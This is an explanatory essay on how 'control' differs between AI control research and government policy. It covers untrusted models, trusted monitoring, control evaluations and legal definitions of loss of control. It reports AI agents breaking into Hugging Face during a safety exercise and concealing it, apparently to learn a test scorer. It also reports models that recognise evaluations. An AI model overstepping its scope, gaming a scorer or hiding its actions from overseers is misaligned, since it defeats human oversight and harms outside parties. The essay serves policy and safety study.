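# What "control" means in AI control research and in government policy

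## What are the two meanings of "control"?

A safety researcher who calls an AI model "controlled" means that the people running it have set up checks that would keep the results acceptable even if the model were working against them. Lawrence Wong, the prime minister of Singapore, used the word more broadly when he wrote on 22 September 2026 that AI "must always remain under human control and oversight" (AsiaOne, *AI holds huge promise, but humans must stay in control*, 2026).

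The researcher uses "control" as it is used in AI control, a field that took its name at the end of 2023. A claim in that field is about one model doing particular work under particular checks, and a test can show the claim to be false. Wong uses the word as governments do, where "human control" covers a range of commitments that people, not AI systems, will direct, limit or decide. He did not say which people he had in mind or what they must be able to do, so his sentence could apply to an engineer with a shutdown switch or to humanity as a whole.

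The US government put AI control on its research agenda in July 2025. A minister in any country who has promised human control may reasonably ask whether researchers are building what that promise requires, and the answer depends on what researchers and governments each mean by "control".

### The research meaning

AI control grew out of a gap in alignment, the main programme of AI safety, which aims to make a model pursue the goals its developers or users intend. Developers can train for alignment, but they have no reliable way to confirm that they have achieved it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), an agenda that more than 100 researchers and officials discussed in Singapore, notes that nobody can inspect a model's goals directly. Developers must therefore rely on its behaviour as evidence, but a model that acts well because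 it has picked up signs of a test will leave the same record as one that has the intended goals.

Evaluators already run into this. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, and that dangerous abilities could therefore go unnoticed before release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested Anthropic's Claude 4.6. Apollo found that the model often put into words that it was being evaluated, and concluded that its own tests could not provide reliable evidence of alignment. This finding does not show that the model is misaligned, meaning that it has goals other than those its developers intended, but it does mean that passing the tests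 would have been weak evidence that the model was aligned.

AI control researchers assume, for planning purposes, that a model may be misaligned. They call it an untrusted model and ask whether the safeguards around it would hold if it turned out to be an adversary. A bank takes the same kind of precaution when it requires two signatures on a large transfer, without accusing the clerk of anything.

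Google DeepMind's plan for avoiding severe harm from very capable AI uses this idea as a backup to training. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) would first try to train a model that does not pursue misaligned goals. They would then add system-level measures to limit the harm if training fails, and they note that people often call these measures "AI control". The approach is inspired by computer security and treats the model as "an untrusted insider", like an employee who already has a badge and a login. A sensible employer gives such a person only the access the job requires and monitors how they use it.

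This work differs from ordinary reliability engineering because the system may be an adversary. Shah and colleagues distinguish misalignment, where a system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent, from mistakes, where the system does not know that its outputs will lead to harm the developer did not intend. (They use "knowingly" broadly enough to include biases that a model has merely learned.) They expect standard practices, such as testing and staged release, to address most mistakes. Mistakes occur more or less at random, so a thousand clean trials are decent evidence about the next thousand. An adversary may behave well through all thousand trials and wait for the one occasion when causing harm benefits it. Checks against an adversary therefore have to be good enough for the worst case, which is much harder to show than good average performance.

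An AI system can therefore be controlled without being aligned, or aligned without being controlled. *Separating the "control problem" from the "alignment problem"*, a forum post that was online by May 2023, sets out the four possible combinations in a two-by-two table. It defines alignment as whatever acts directly on an AI agent's policy, meaning how the agent selects its actions, and control as the tools that limit damage without changing that policy, such as monitoring, caps on capability, and a kill switch. In one of its examples, parents who force a drug-addicted child into rehab and watch the child constantly have control without alignment, while parents of a successful child who has moved out and opened a separate bank account have alignment without control.

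The post says that if a misaligned system has a working kill switch, humanity should probably just use it, with some exceptions. Later control researchers are less quick to do so. They typically study how to get useful work out of a model while its goals remain in doubt, because developers are going to use such models anyway. The post also expected control tools to be useful before or around the point where AI reaches human ability and useless once AI is far beyond it, a limit the field has had to accept.

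Older writers did not separate control from alignment so clearly. Stuart Russell's 2019 book, *Human Compatible*, has "the problem of control" in its subtitle. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem as making sure that machine objectives match human values, which is now called alignment. The narrow use of "AI control" dates from December 2023, when Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research, a non-profit safety organisation, published a paper of that name with their collaborators. The forum post shows that people were already making the distinction. Redwood's contribution was to name the field and to test experimentally which safety measures still work when the model is deliberately trying to defeat them.

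### Monitors, protocols and the red-team game

Researchers use the term "control protocol" for the set of rules and checks under which an untrusted model may work. The protocol specifies what the model can access, who or what reviews its output, and what happens when a review raises suspicion. People are too slow and too expensive to review everything a busy model produces. A second copy of the same model could review it all, but if the original is misaligned, the copy probably is too, and it may well approve the very outputs it should block.

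The usual method is trusted monitoring. A weaker model, which researchers judge unlikely to be scheming (pursuing hidden goals while appearing to cooperate), scores each piece of the stronger model's work for how suspicious it looks. People then review the pieces with the highest scores.

Suppose, for example, that a model makes 1,000 changes to a company's software in a week, one of them is sabotage, and the staff have time to review 20. If they pick 20 at random, they have a 2% chance of reviewing the sabotage. If they instead review the 20 changes that the monitor scores highest, and the monitor ranks the sabotage in its top 20 half the time, the chance rises to 50% without any extra human review. But an adversary would choose the change that the monitor is worst at judging, so the monitor's record on ordinary bad code is a poor guide to how well it would catch deliberately concealed sabotage.

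Researchers call a monitor "trusted" because they judge that it is too weak to scheme, not because anyone has shown that it has good goals. One objection is that a weak system cannot control a strong one. Song and colleagues cite Ashby's law, a principle from cybernetics that a control system must generally be at least as complex as the system it controls if there are to be safety guarantees. A control researcher can answer that acceptable risk is enough, and that the protocol also includes people and limits on access. This answer is fair for models roughly like today's, but it becomes less convincing as the gap in ability between the monitor and the model it watches widens. Shah and colleagues acknowledge the same problem for supervision in general.

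The wording of the Singapore Consensus has shifted accordingly. The 2025 edition (Song et al.) describes monitoring smarter untrusted systems with "trusted weaker systems", while the 2026 edition (Bengio et al.) describes monitoring them with a combination of humans and "relatively trusted weaker systems". The 2026 edition also adds a research gap that it treats as central: developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI inside their own companies, but nobody has verified that the overseers are aligned.

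Researchers test whether a protocol works by running a control evaluation, which is a game between two teams. The blue team designs the protocol and tries to get useful work from the untrusted model without harm. The red team plays the model, usually knows the protocol, and tries to get a harmful act past it. Researchers report both safety and usefulness because improving one tends to reduce the other. Blocking every output would be perfectly safe but produce no useful work, while blocking nothing would produce the most work with no protection. Between these extremes, each additional check takes staff time, delays good output and rejects some of it by mistake.

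Shah and colleagues argue that a real attacker might put in far more effort than any test team, so stress tests against human misuse should compensate by giving the red team full knowledge of the defences or by loosening the defences. They expect this kind of test to carry over to misalignment. They also see value in keeping the red team separate from the people who built the protections, because the two groups could otherwise share blind spots. The results can then go into a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

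In this vocabulary, "controlled" describes the arrangement a model is used in rather than the model itself, much as saying that a caged tiger is under control mostly describes the cage. If a company gives the same model a new tool or cuts the number of reviewers, the earlier result no longer applies.

Not all technical authors use the word so narrowly. The glossary in both editions of the Singapore Consensus defines control as monitoring a system after its creation and intervening where needed, often in a feedback loop, so that it behaves as desired. This is the engineering sense of the word, which includes thermostats and doesn't require an adversary. Song and colleagues used "AI control", in quotation marks, for one type of control in this broader sense, namely set-ups that can monitor and intervene even while the untrusted system is trying to subvert them. The chapter on control in the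 2026 edition no longer uses that label, and related work on monitoring untrusted systems appears under "scalable oversight", the study of how less capable systems might supervise more capable ones.

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) draws a different distinction. It reserves "control" for operational measures that people take before or during a system's operation to prevent failures, and uses "oversight" for review after the event and for policy and governance functions. By these definitions, AI control research is only partly control, and red-teaming, which provides much of the field's evidence, is oversight. The disagreement is about labels, but a legislator who writes "control" into a statute could easily get three different answers from three experts about what it covers.

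### What governments mean by the word

Governments came to the word "control" separately. In November 2023, a month before the Redwood paper, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI Safety Summit, in England. The 2026 International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al.) summarises the risks that the signatories saw at the frontier of AI as including misuse, issues of control and cybersecurity. The Declaration's own phrase is "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", which links control with alignment, two ideas that the Redwood researchers were about to separate. The signatories did not specify who should hold control or what holding it would take, and that vagueness was probably useful in a first joint text between rivals.

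Chin and colleagues argue that control is always relative to at least who has it and at what level. A school teacher can control a class, and a political party can control a country, without the kind of physical lever that engineering definitions assume. Sorting the commitments in official texts from 2023 to 2026 by who has control and at what level gives four senses of the word.

The more concrete meaning is command over a particular system, where the person responsible for a machine can direct it, overrule it and switch it off. The clearest official version is Article 14 of the EU's 2024 AI Act, which requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to disregard or reverse its output, and to halt it with a stop button or a similar procedure. Manheim and Homewood quote a definition of control from the literature on company boards that fits this meaning well: "the capacity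 to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action".

A stop button takes some engineering. Song and colleagues point out that a system may run in many places at once, and that some tasks, such as driving, need something else to take over when the system stops. Command is closer to the research meaning of "control" than anything else in the policy vocabulary, but the two still differ. A stop button helps only if somebody knows when to press it, and control researchers spend most of their effort on catching the harmful act in time, assuming that the system may be hiding it. Article 14 uses the term "human oversight", and Manheim and Homewood complain that the Act relies on this oversight to make AI governable without clearly defining what it requires.

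Other promises concern only the moment of decision. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, meeting in Lima, affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Under that commitment, an AI system could still sort the warnings and draw up the options beforehand, as long as a person made the decision. The same idea appears in civilian settings. Song and colleagues describe override procedures that require a human in the loop for the key choices when a system makes high-stakes decisions. Either the system or the person can prompt the intervention. They think the main difficulty is designing systems that balance efficiency with safety.

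Manheim and Homewood worry that the human may be there only to tick a box. If the person just approves what the machine has already settled, or has no time to think about the decision, they sign off without exercising judgement. Promising that a human will decide is different from promising that humans will have command over the system. A government could keep the first promise with a machine that was hard to switch off, provided the machine never made the critical choice, and could break it by ordering a perfectly obedient machine to decide alone.

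A third kind of control is the state's control over companies. On 21 September 2026, the day before his post, Wong and 21 other leaders signed the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The signatories, who include the German chancellor, the Canadian prime minister and the president of the European Commission, declare that "AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control". They ask companies to develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks. They ask governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN member states to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds.

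The text has "control" in its title but contains little about controlling a model. Its requests are for public knowledge of what companies are building and some public power to insist on tests. None mentions a shutdown switch or a decision reserved for humans. The power to insist on tests is somewhat vague, because the signatories ask companies for "mandatory" testing without naming the authority that would make it mandatory. The research meaning of "control" appears only in the leaders' reasons for the requests. They cite capable systems that circumvented testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems, which is the sort of behaviour that control protocols exist to contain.

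Wong's own explanations support the same reading. In the post quoted in The Straits Times's *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*, he wrote that effective safeguards will need international cooperation because the risks cross borders. On 28 October 2026 he suggested a pilot scheme in which countries would exchange reports of AI failures and near misses, modelled on aviation. The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation* gives the details. Such a scheme is sensible and would give governments a better view of developers, but it would not by itself let anyone command a particular model.

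Public authority and AI control can each exist without the other. A company might run an excellent control protocol on an internal model that no regulator knows about, and a regulator might have full legal power over a company whose protocol would fail the first time a model seriously tried to subvert it. Any link between the two has to come from rules that require the company to show evidence that its protocol works.

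The widest sense of "control" is humanity's power over its own future. The President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), issued on the day of the declaration, uses this sense when it states the aim that the most advanced models should remain *ihmiskunnan hallinnassa*, under the control of humankind. *Ihmiskunnan* refers only to the species as a whole, whereas the English "human control" can also mean control by an individual, such as an operator.

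Control at the level of humanity as a whole is hard to tie to any one AI system. Chin and colleagues define being in control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and they distinguish losing control of AI systems from losing the ability to influence the world in desired ways. They say many writers imply that the first loss leads to the second, although it is not always clear how. The International AI Safety Report makes a similar separation. It lists loss of control under malfunctions, along with reliability, and risks to human autonomy under systemic risks, along with effects on the labour market. A head of government who promises that humanity will stay in control is making a promise about both categories, but a protocol for one model can address only malfunctions.

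In China's official documents, the meaning of "control" shifts between these senses. In the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping announced in October 2023, the Chinese government calls on research and development bodies to "ensure that AI always remains under human control" and to build technologies that people can review, monitor and trace. Wong's sentence three years later is almost identical, but the Chinese text specifically assigns the duty to those who build the systems. It also links control to monitoring and traceability, which keeps the meaning close to command over particular systems. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, released in September 2025 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, adds the prevention of loss of control to its governing principles, which extends the concern from the builder's duty to a danger for society at large.

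Neither China nor the United States, the two largest AI powers, signed the declaration of September 2026. Nine more countries joined soon after its publication, according to The Independent Singapore, but China and the United States were not among them. Chinese leaders had by then been using the declaration's central phrase for almost three years, but they had not signed on to its requests for independent evaluation, shared incident reports and a possible international institution.

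## When do laws and official reports say control has been lost?

A government that has promised human control of AI will eventually have to judge whether that control has been lost. Four official texts bear on that judgement: a European code of practice, an international scientific report, a bill in the US Senate and a Californian statute. Under the European code, people can lose control of a model briefly and then regain it, whereas the scientific report's definition excludes any loss that people can easily undo. Under the Californian statute, whether control has been lost depends largely on whether anyone was hurt.

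### What the four texts require

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary guide that developers of the most capable models can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter lists loss of control as one of four systemic risks and describes it as the risk that people will no longer be able to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Because of the "or", losing any one of these abilities is enough. Control is also lost under this wording if a model usually follows instructions but ignores them when it matters, because people cannot direct it "reliably". The phrase does not require that anyone suffer harm or that the loss last.

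The rest of the chapter narrows this somewhat. A systemic risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread that impact at scale. The Code lists difficulty of reversal as a contributing feature of systemic risk, not an essential one. The Code's test of harm therefore applies to the risk rather than to each event. For example, one unwanted purchase by an AI agent does not affect the EU market, but it may reveal a fault that could affect it.

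The International AI Safety Report defines loss of control much more strictly. In the 2025 edition, it meant that at least one general-purpose AI system was running "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". The word "anyone's" excludes theft, because a criminal who runs a stolen model controls it even though the developer no longer does. The 2025 Singapore Consensus used almost the same definition, with "human control" in place of "anyone's control".

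The 2026 edition may be a little broader. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a law firm's summary, still describes systems that operate outside anyone's control. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, says the new edition warns that regaining control can be expensive or even impossible. "Expensive" is a weaker condition than "no clear path". A company that has to replace all its servers to get rid of a system has a clear but very expensive path, and its case now counts as a loss of control if the ASIS summary follows the report closely.

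The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would have the Department of Energy evaluate how likely loss-of-control scenarios are. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, reproduce the bill's definition, which a system meets by doing any one of seven things. The first six are acting against its instructions or programming, departing from rules its designers or operators set, changing its safety constraints without permission, working outside its intended scope, pursuing unintended goals, and subverting oversight or shutdown. A system also meets the definition if it "otherwise behaves in an unpredictable manner so as to be harmful to humanity".

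Read literally, the list covers ordinary malfunction. A customer-service bot that offers a discount its operator told it never to mention meets the first alternative, which requires only that a system act against its instructions. A court could apply the closing words about harm to humanity to the whole list, and the word "otherwise" gives it some grounds to do so. But the drafters attached those words only to unpredictable behaviour. They presumably also wanted to cover a system that disables its own shutdown mechanism, even if it has not yet hurt anyone.

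California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident", one of which is loss of control of a frontier model "causing death or bodily injury", according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). An amendment added the death-or-injury condition, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a commentary on the law, so the earlier wording presumably covered harmless cases too. Under the enacted wording, a single injury is enough, but the clause would not cover a model that ran a company's servers against the company's will for a month and injured nobody. The law is also vague about what counts as losing control. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) finds that neither SB 53 nor the EU Code has a definition complete enough to guide consistent oversight.

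SB 53 also covers incidents in which a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, even if nobody is hurt. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that the behaviour must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. The statutory text in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve certain kinds of conduct, such as a model evading the control of its developer or user.

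The deception clause comes closer than anything else in the four texts to the research meaning of control, because it covers a model that works against the people watching it and applies before the damage is done.

| Text | Must the model intend it? | Must serious harm follow? | Must it be irreversible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | No | Not for an event, but the risk must have a significant impact on the EU market | No |
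| International AI Safety Report | No | No | Nearly: there must be no clear or cheap way back |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | No | Only under the last of seven alternatives | No |
| SB 53, loss of control | No | Death or bodily injury | No |
| SB 53, deceiving the developer | It must use deceptive techniques | No, but catastrophic risk must rise materially | No |
| AI control (research sense) | No, though researchers plan for a model that does | The outcome must be unacceptable | No |

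None of the texts makes the model's intent a general condition for loss of control, which is sensible because nobody can inspect a model's goals directly. The phrase "deceptive techniques" in SB 53 comes closest, but much depends on what deception means. The glossary of the European Commission's Code offers a workable definition based on effects, namely behaviours that "systematically produce false beliefs in others". If California read its clause the same way, an investigator could use records of what the model did and what its developer came to believe to decide whether the model had used deceptive techniques.

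Intent matters even less where people give control away. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, review the literature and describe a passive form of loss of control, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight for reasons of their own. This slow change could meet the International AI Safety Report's definition even if no system resisted anyone.

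### Apollo's scale of severity and persistence

Stix and colleagues wanted a definition that policymakers could act on. They first looked at existing definitions in the AI literature but found no consensus. Definitions from other dangerous industries didn't help either. In aviation, loss of control can mean that an aircraft leaves its intended flight path, while in the nuclear industry it can mean a runaway chain reaction or a misplaced radioactive source. They then tried to work out from published scenarios what writers on AI mean by the term.

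They reviewed 130 works from academia, think tanks and government agencies, and looked for passages that explain in causal detail how an AI system could bring about some outcome. They kept the scenarios that could reasonably fit the definition in the EU Code, the Senate bill, the 2025 International AI Safety Report or the 2025 Singapore Consensus. That left 40 scenarios, of which 12 were concrete enough for the team to estimate their economic cost. Four of the 12 end in human extinction. The others include two engineered pandemics, two failures of critical infrastructure and a large war.

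The team plotted each scenario on two axes, severity and persistence. Severity is how many people the event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to stop the AI system from doing more harm and to halt any harmful process it has already started. An event can do permanent damage without being persistent. For example, if firefighters put out a hospital fire within an hour, the fire was not persistent, even if the building is beyond repair.

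Both axes run from 0 to 100 and use economic damage as a stand-in, on a logarithmic scale:

score = 100 × log₁₀(damage in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

Scores range from 0 for $1 of damage to 100 for $550 trillion. The least damaging of the 12 scenarios causes about $30 billion in damage, which scores about 71.

Two boundaries divide the chart into three degrees:

- **Deviation** covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience and are fairly easy to contain. Its upper limit is about $1.4 billion, a score of 62. The figure comes from a 2011 assessment led by the US Department of Homeland Security, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost $1 billion or more. The team adjusted that sum for inflation.
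- **Bounded loss of control** covers great damage that people can contain with difficulty, perhaps at great cost. Eight of the 12 scenarios belong here.
- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction. The remaining four scenarios belong here.

Stix and colleagues argue that a deviation should not count as loss of control. Their examples are a coding agent that wiped a company's database after being told to change nothing, and an OpenAI agent that bought a product when its user had asked only for the cheapest option. Both cases fit the literal wording of the EU Code, because the users could not reliably direct the system. But Stix and colleagues think the Code's drafters cannot have meant to include them, partly because the concrete scenarios in the literature are all larger and partly because such events could hardly have a significant impact on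 the EU market.

The argument from the market is better, though it shows only that a small event is not itself a systemic risk. The argument from the literature is weak because people who write scenarios about AI tend to choose dramatic ones. Small events would therefore be missing from a sample of 12 whether or not the term covers them.

The team acknowledges that its boundaries are inexact, and it calls the upper one illustrative because it found no numerical definition of an existential catastrophe. It also accepts that economic damage may not be the best measure, and that extinction may be over-represented because it is easy to put a monetary value on. It left out human disempowerment as too uncertain.

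The team admits that it used the same dollar figure for both axes, because the scenarios rarely contain enough detail to estimate persistence separately and it considers the two roughly equivalent in these cases. This matters more than the team suggests, because it puts every scenario on the diagonal and in effect leaves the chart with one dimension.

Apollo's chart has no proper place for events that are high in severity or persistence but not both. Suppose a program copies itself onto thousands of computers, does no damage, and defeats every attempt to remove it. Under the International AI Safety Report's definition, this would clearly be a loss of control, but on Apollo's chart it would be a deviation because it does almost no harm. Readers have already begun to interpret the chart's middle category, bounded loss of control, differently. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control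 from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) summarises it as high in severity and low in persistence, whereas Stix and colleagues describe it as difficult to contain.

A scale based on damage is useful for ranking disasters and planning responses, but less useful for warning people that they are losing control. Stix and colleagues themselves call loss of control a "creeping problem", in which people may be unable to say when they lost control and the harm may not have happened yet. They add that some contained deviations may be early warnings of something worse.

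### The Hugging Face intrusion

VOA, the US international broadcaster, citing Reuters, reported that nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise in July 2026 and tried to hide their activity. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents were the likely attackers.

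The Senate bill's definition clearly covers this case. The agents worked far outside their intended scope, and concealing what they had done looks like an attempt to subvert oversight. But the definition would also cover a single agent that opened one forbidden web page, so meeting it is a poor guide to how worried anyone should be.

The case also fits the wording of the EU Code, because OpenAI could not reliably direct agents that attacked a company outside the exercise. It is less clear whether OpenAI could shut them down. It moved to contain them once it had identified them, a week after the attack had ended. Before then, it may have had a working off switch but no known reason to use it. The Code's list of abilities does not include finding out what a model has done. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* covers this for models that developers use internally.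 Its test is whether people can still reliably "constrain, audit, reverse, or halt" the changes that AI makes. By that test, a developer that cannot audit its agents has a control problem even if its off switch works.

The intrusion would probably not qualify as a systemic risk by itself, since nothing in VOA's account suggests a significant effect on the EU market. On Apollo's scale, it would be a deviation unless the damage turned out to exceed $1.4 billion. A European regulator could still treat it as evidence of a systemic risk, which the Code asks developers to assess.

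The incident was not a loss of control under the International AI Safety Report's definition. The agents may have been outside anyone's control during the attack, but people had a way to regain it, and OpenAI used it. The way to regain control was arguably unclear before 20 July, because OpenAI had not yet identified the agents as its own, but by that standard every undiscovered fault would be a loss of control until someone noticed it.

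SB 53's loss-of-control clause doesn't apply if nobody died or was injured, and VOA mentions no casualties. The deception clause might apply, but its three conditions are open to dispute. The agents must have deceived OpenAI, not just Hugging Face. The exercise must not have been designed to elicit deception, and a test of hacking skill is not obviously a test of deception. The conduct must also demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI could argue that a break-in at a model-sharing platform falls far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. California could reply that hundreds of agents attacking together and hiding the evidence indicates what such models might do elsewhere.

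Because of the injury condition, whether an incident counts as a loss of control also depends on luck. The effects of losing control would depend on a system's powers and objectives, according to a UK House of Lords Library briefing. If the same agents had broken into a hospital's network and a patient had died as a result, SB 53's loss-of-control clause could have applied to much the same behaviour.

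In the research sense, control failed, whatever the agents wanted, because checks meant to contain the exercise's effects let through an attack on an outside company. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, judged in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked. If that is right, they were not plotting against OpenAI, which is reassuring about their goals. The failure of the checks is still alarming, because a control protocol is meant to hold against a model that is trying hard to defeat its developer, and these checks failed against agents with a much narrower aim.

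The events of July also count as a loss of control under two other technical definitions. Uuk and colleagues say control is lost when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. Barrett and colleagues, who borrow a method from safety engineering, say it is lost once a system operates outside its safety constraints.

The Hugging Face intrusion is also the kind of evidence that researchers have lacked. Uuk and colleagues assessed 19 empirical studies of properties such as deception and self-preservation, and on that basis judged loss of control "weakly plausible". That rating describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of losing control. None of the studies did well on whether its findings would carry over to real use. The intrusion began in a test but reached a real company, although it is still one incident involving one developer's agents.

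The verdicts differ mainly because the definitions apply at different moments. The Senate bill's definition applies as soon as a system misbehaves, and the research definition applies as soon as the checks let through something unacceptable. California's loss-of-control clause applies only after an injury. The International AI Safety Report's definition can be applied with confidence only after people have looked for a way to regain control and failed to find one. That definition is sensible for describing a catastrophe, but a government that waited for such proof would warn its neighbours far too late.

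### What would the United States and China have to tell each other?

After their summit in late September 2026, the United States and China agreed to continue talks on the most advanced AI and to set up a channel for communicating about dangerous incidents, VOA reported. They have not fully settled what to call the talks. The United States calls them the Super Intelligence Dialogue, while the Chinese statement refers to a China–US AI dialogue, The Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (September 2026). The next round is due around the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November.

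Liu Chong of CICIR, a Chinese think tank, has proposed that the United States and China develop shared terms for AI risks. This would help because the four texts differ so much that a Chinese official who heard from Washington that an American developer had "lost control" of a model could not tell whether this meant a disobedient chatbot or a catastrophe. For an incident channel, the two governments need a notification threshold, which is a rule for which events one side must report to the other. They would not need to agree on what control is to set one.

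The experts VOA interviewed disagree about where that threshold should be. Paul Triolo, of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, thinks a likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan, of the Brookings Institution, expects the two sides to concentrate on incidents that severely harm people or the economy, such as an AI system accidentally attacking a hospital's computers and forcing it to close. The Hugging Face intrusion would probably meet Triolo's test but not Chan's. Under Chan's test, Beijing might not have been told anything until a similar agent reached a more dangerous target.

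The threshold should depend on events that officials can establish quickly. The reporting rules in the European Commission's Code do this, setting deadlines without using the term "loss of control". A developer has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The Hugging Face intrusion would fit most naturally under cybersecurity breaches. The developer could report it without first deciding whether control had been lost or what the agents' goals had been.

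The two governments would also have to agree when the reporting period begins. Under the Code, it begins when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the breach is enough to require a report. A five-day deadline would have fallen on 25 July if counted from OpenAI's discovery on 20 July, but on 18 July, before that discovery, if counted from the end of the attack. Counting from awareness is fairer to companies, but it favours those that monitor their models badly, because they learn of incidents later. A threshold could reduce that advantage by requiring a notice as soon as the victim of an attack has good reason to suspect an AI agent, even if nobody yet knows whose it is.

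Events during testing need a separate rule. SB 53 sensibly excludes deception in evaluations designed to elicit it, since developers would otherwise have a reason to stop looking for it. A broader exemption for anything that happens during testing would have excluded the Hugging Face intrusion. It would be better to exempt only events whose effects stayed inside the test. The two sides would also have to decide whether to report near misses, which are often the most informative events but also the most embarrassing to share. The Code defines near misses as situations where a serious incident could have occurred but did not.

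The level of contact should depend on how serious the event is. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, told VOA that an incident affecting nuclear command and control or similarly critical infrastructure should quickly reach the leaders of both countries. Most incidents should stay below that level. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes five warning levels, starting at zero for normal operation with no observed signs of trouble. A similar scale would let technical staff exchange reports on minor events without alarming their superiors. Sisson also distinguishes accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A state is unlikely to give notice of an attack it has ordered, so states will mostly use the channel to report accidents. The channel may be most valuable for telling the other side that an intrusion was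 not deliberate, but the other side will need some reason to believe it.

Triolo notes that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, because a government cannot share information it does not have. He also thinks that whether the channel lasts will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. A useful report would include what the agents reached and whether they have been stopped, but details of how they got in could help the other side break into systems the same way. The reporting threshold therefore needs an accompanying limit on what each notice must contain.

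## What did the US government do with the research term?

The four texts above deal with losing control. In June 2026 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military, defined the term "AI control" for a research programme it was about to fund. DARPA took the term from a White House plan that had left it undefined, and its definition was broad enough to include alignment.

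### The Action Plan's reason for wanting control

The term entered federal policy on 23 July 2025 with the White House's *America's AI Action Plan*. In a short passage headed "Invest in AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness Breakthroughs", the White House says engineers often cannot explain why a language model produced a particular output, which makes the model's behaviour hard to predict. This unpredictability makes it hard to use models in defence and other work where lives are at stake, according to AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an unofficial archive copy of the text. The White House expected research on these problems to let the United States use AI more fully in national security.

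This is a reason to want reliable systems. The passage does not mention a model that works against its operators, and such a model could seem quite predictable until it caused harm.

The passage does not define "control". It recommends a DARPA-led programme to advance "AI interpretability, AI control systems, and adversarial robustness". An engineer could read "AI control systems" as control systems that run on AI, though the other two items in the list make that unlikely. The passage also proposes a hackathon to test AI systems for several things, including "use control", which presumably concerns who may use a system and for what.

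Breaking Defense's *How the Pentagon plays into Trump's sprawling artificial intelligence 'Action Plan'* pointed out that the plan recommends actions but does not order them. Joe O'Brien, a researcher at the think tank IAPS, welcomed the DARPA programme. But he and his colleague Oliver Guest objected that the plan's focus on a race with China downplays the risk of powerful AI systems operating outside any human's control. The White House had asked for research on control without giving that risk as a reason.

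### How DARPA defined the term

DARPA named the programme AI Forge and runs it with the National Science Foundation and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body. To set the agenda, DARPA held a workshop in January 2026 with eight frontier AI companies, which it does not name, and chief AI officers from more than fifteen military and intelligence agencies. DARPA reports that the participants agreed on the research challenges. It does not list universities among them, although universities are to do the research. DARPA also consulted the people who wrote the Action Plan.

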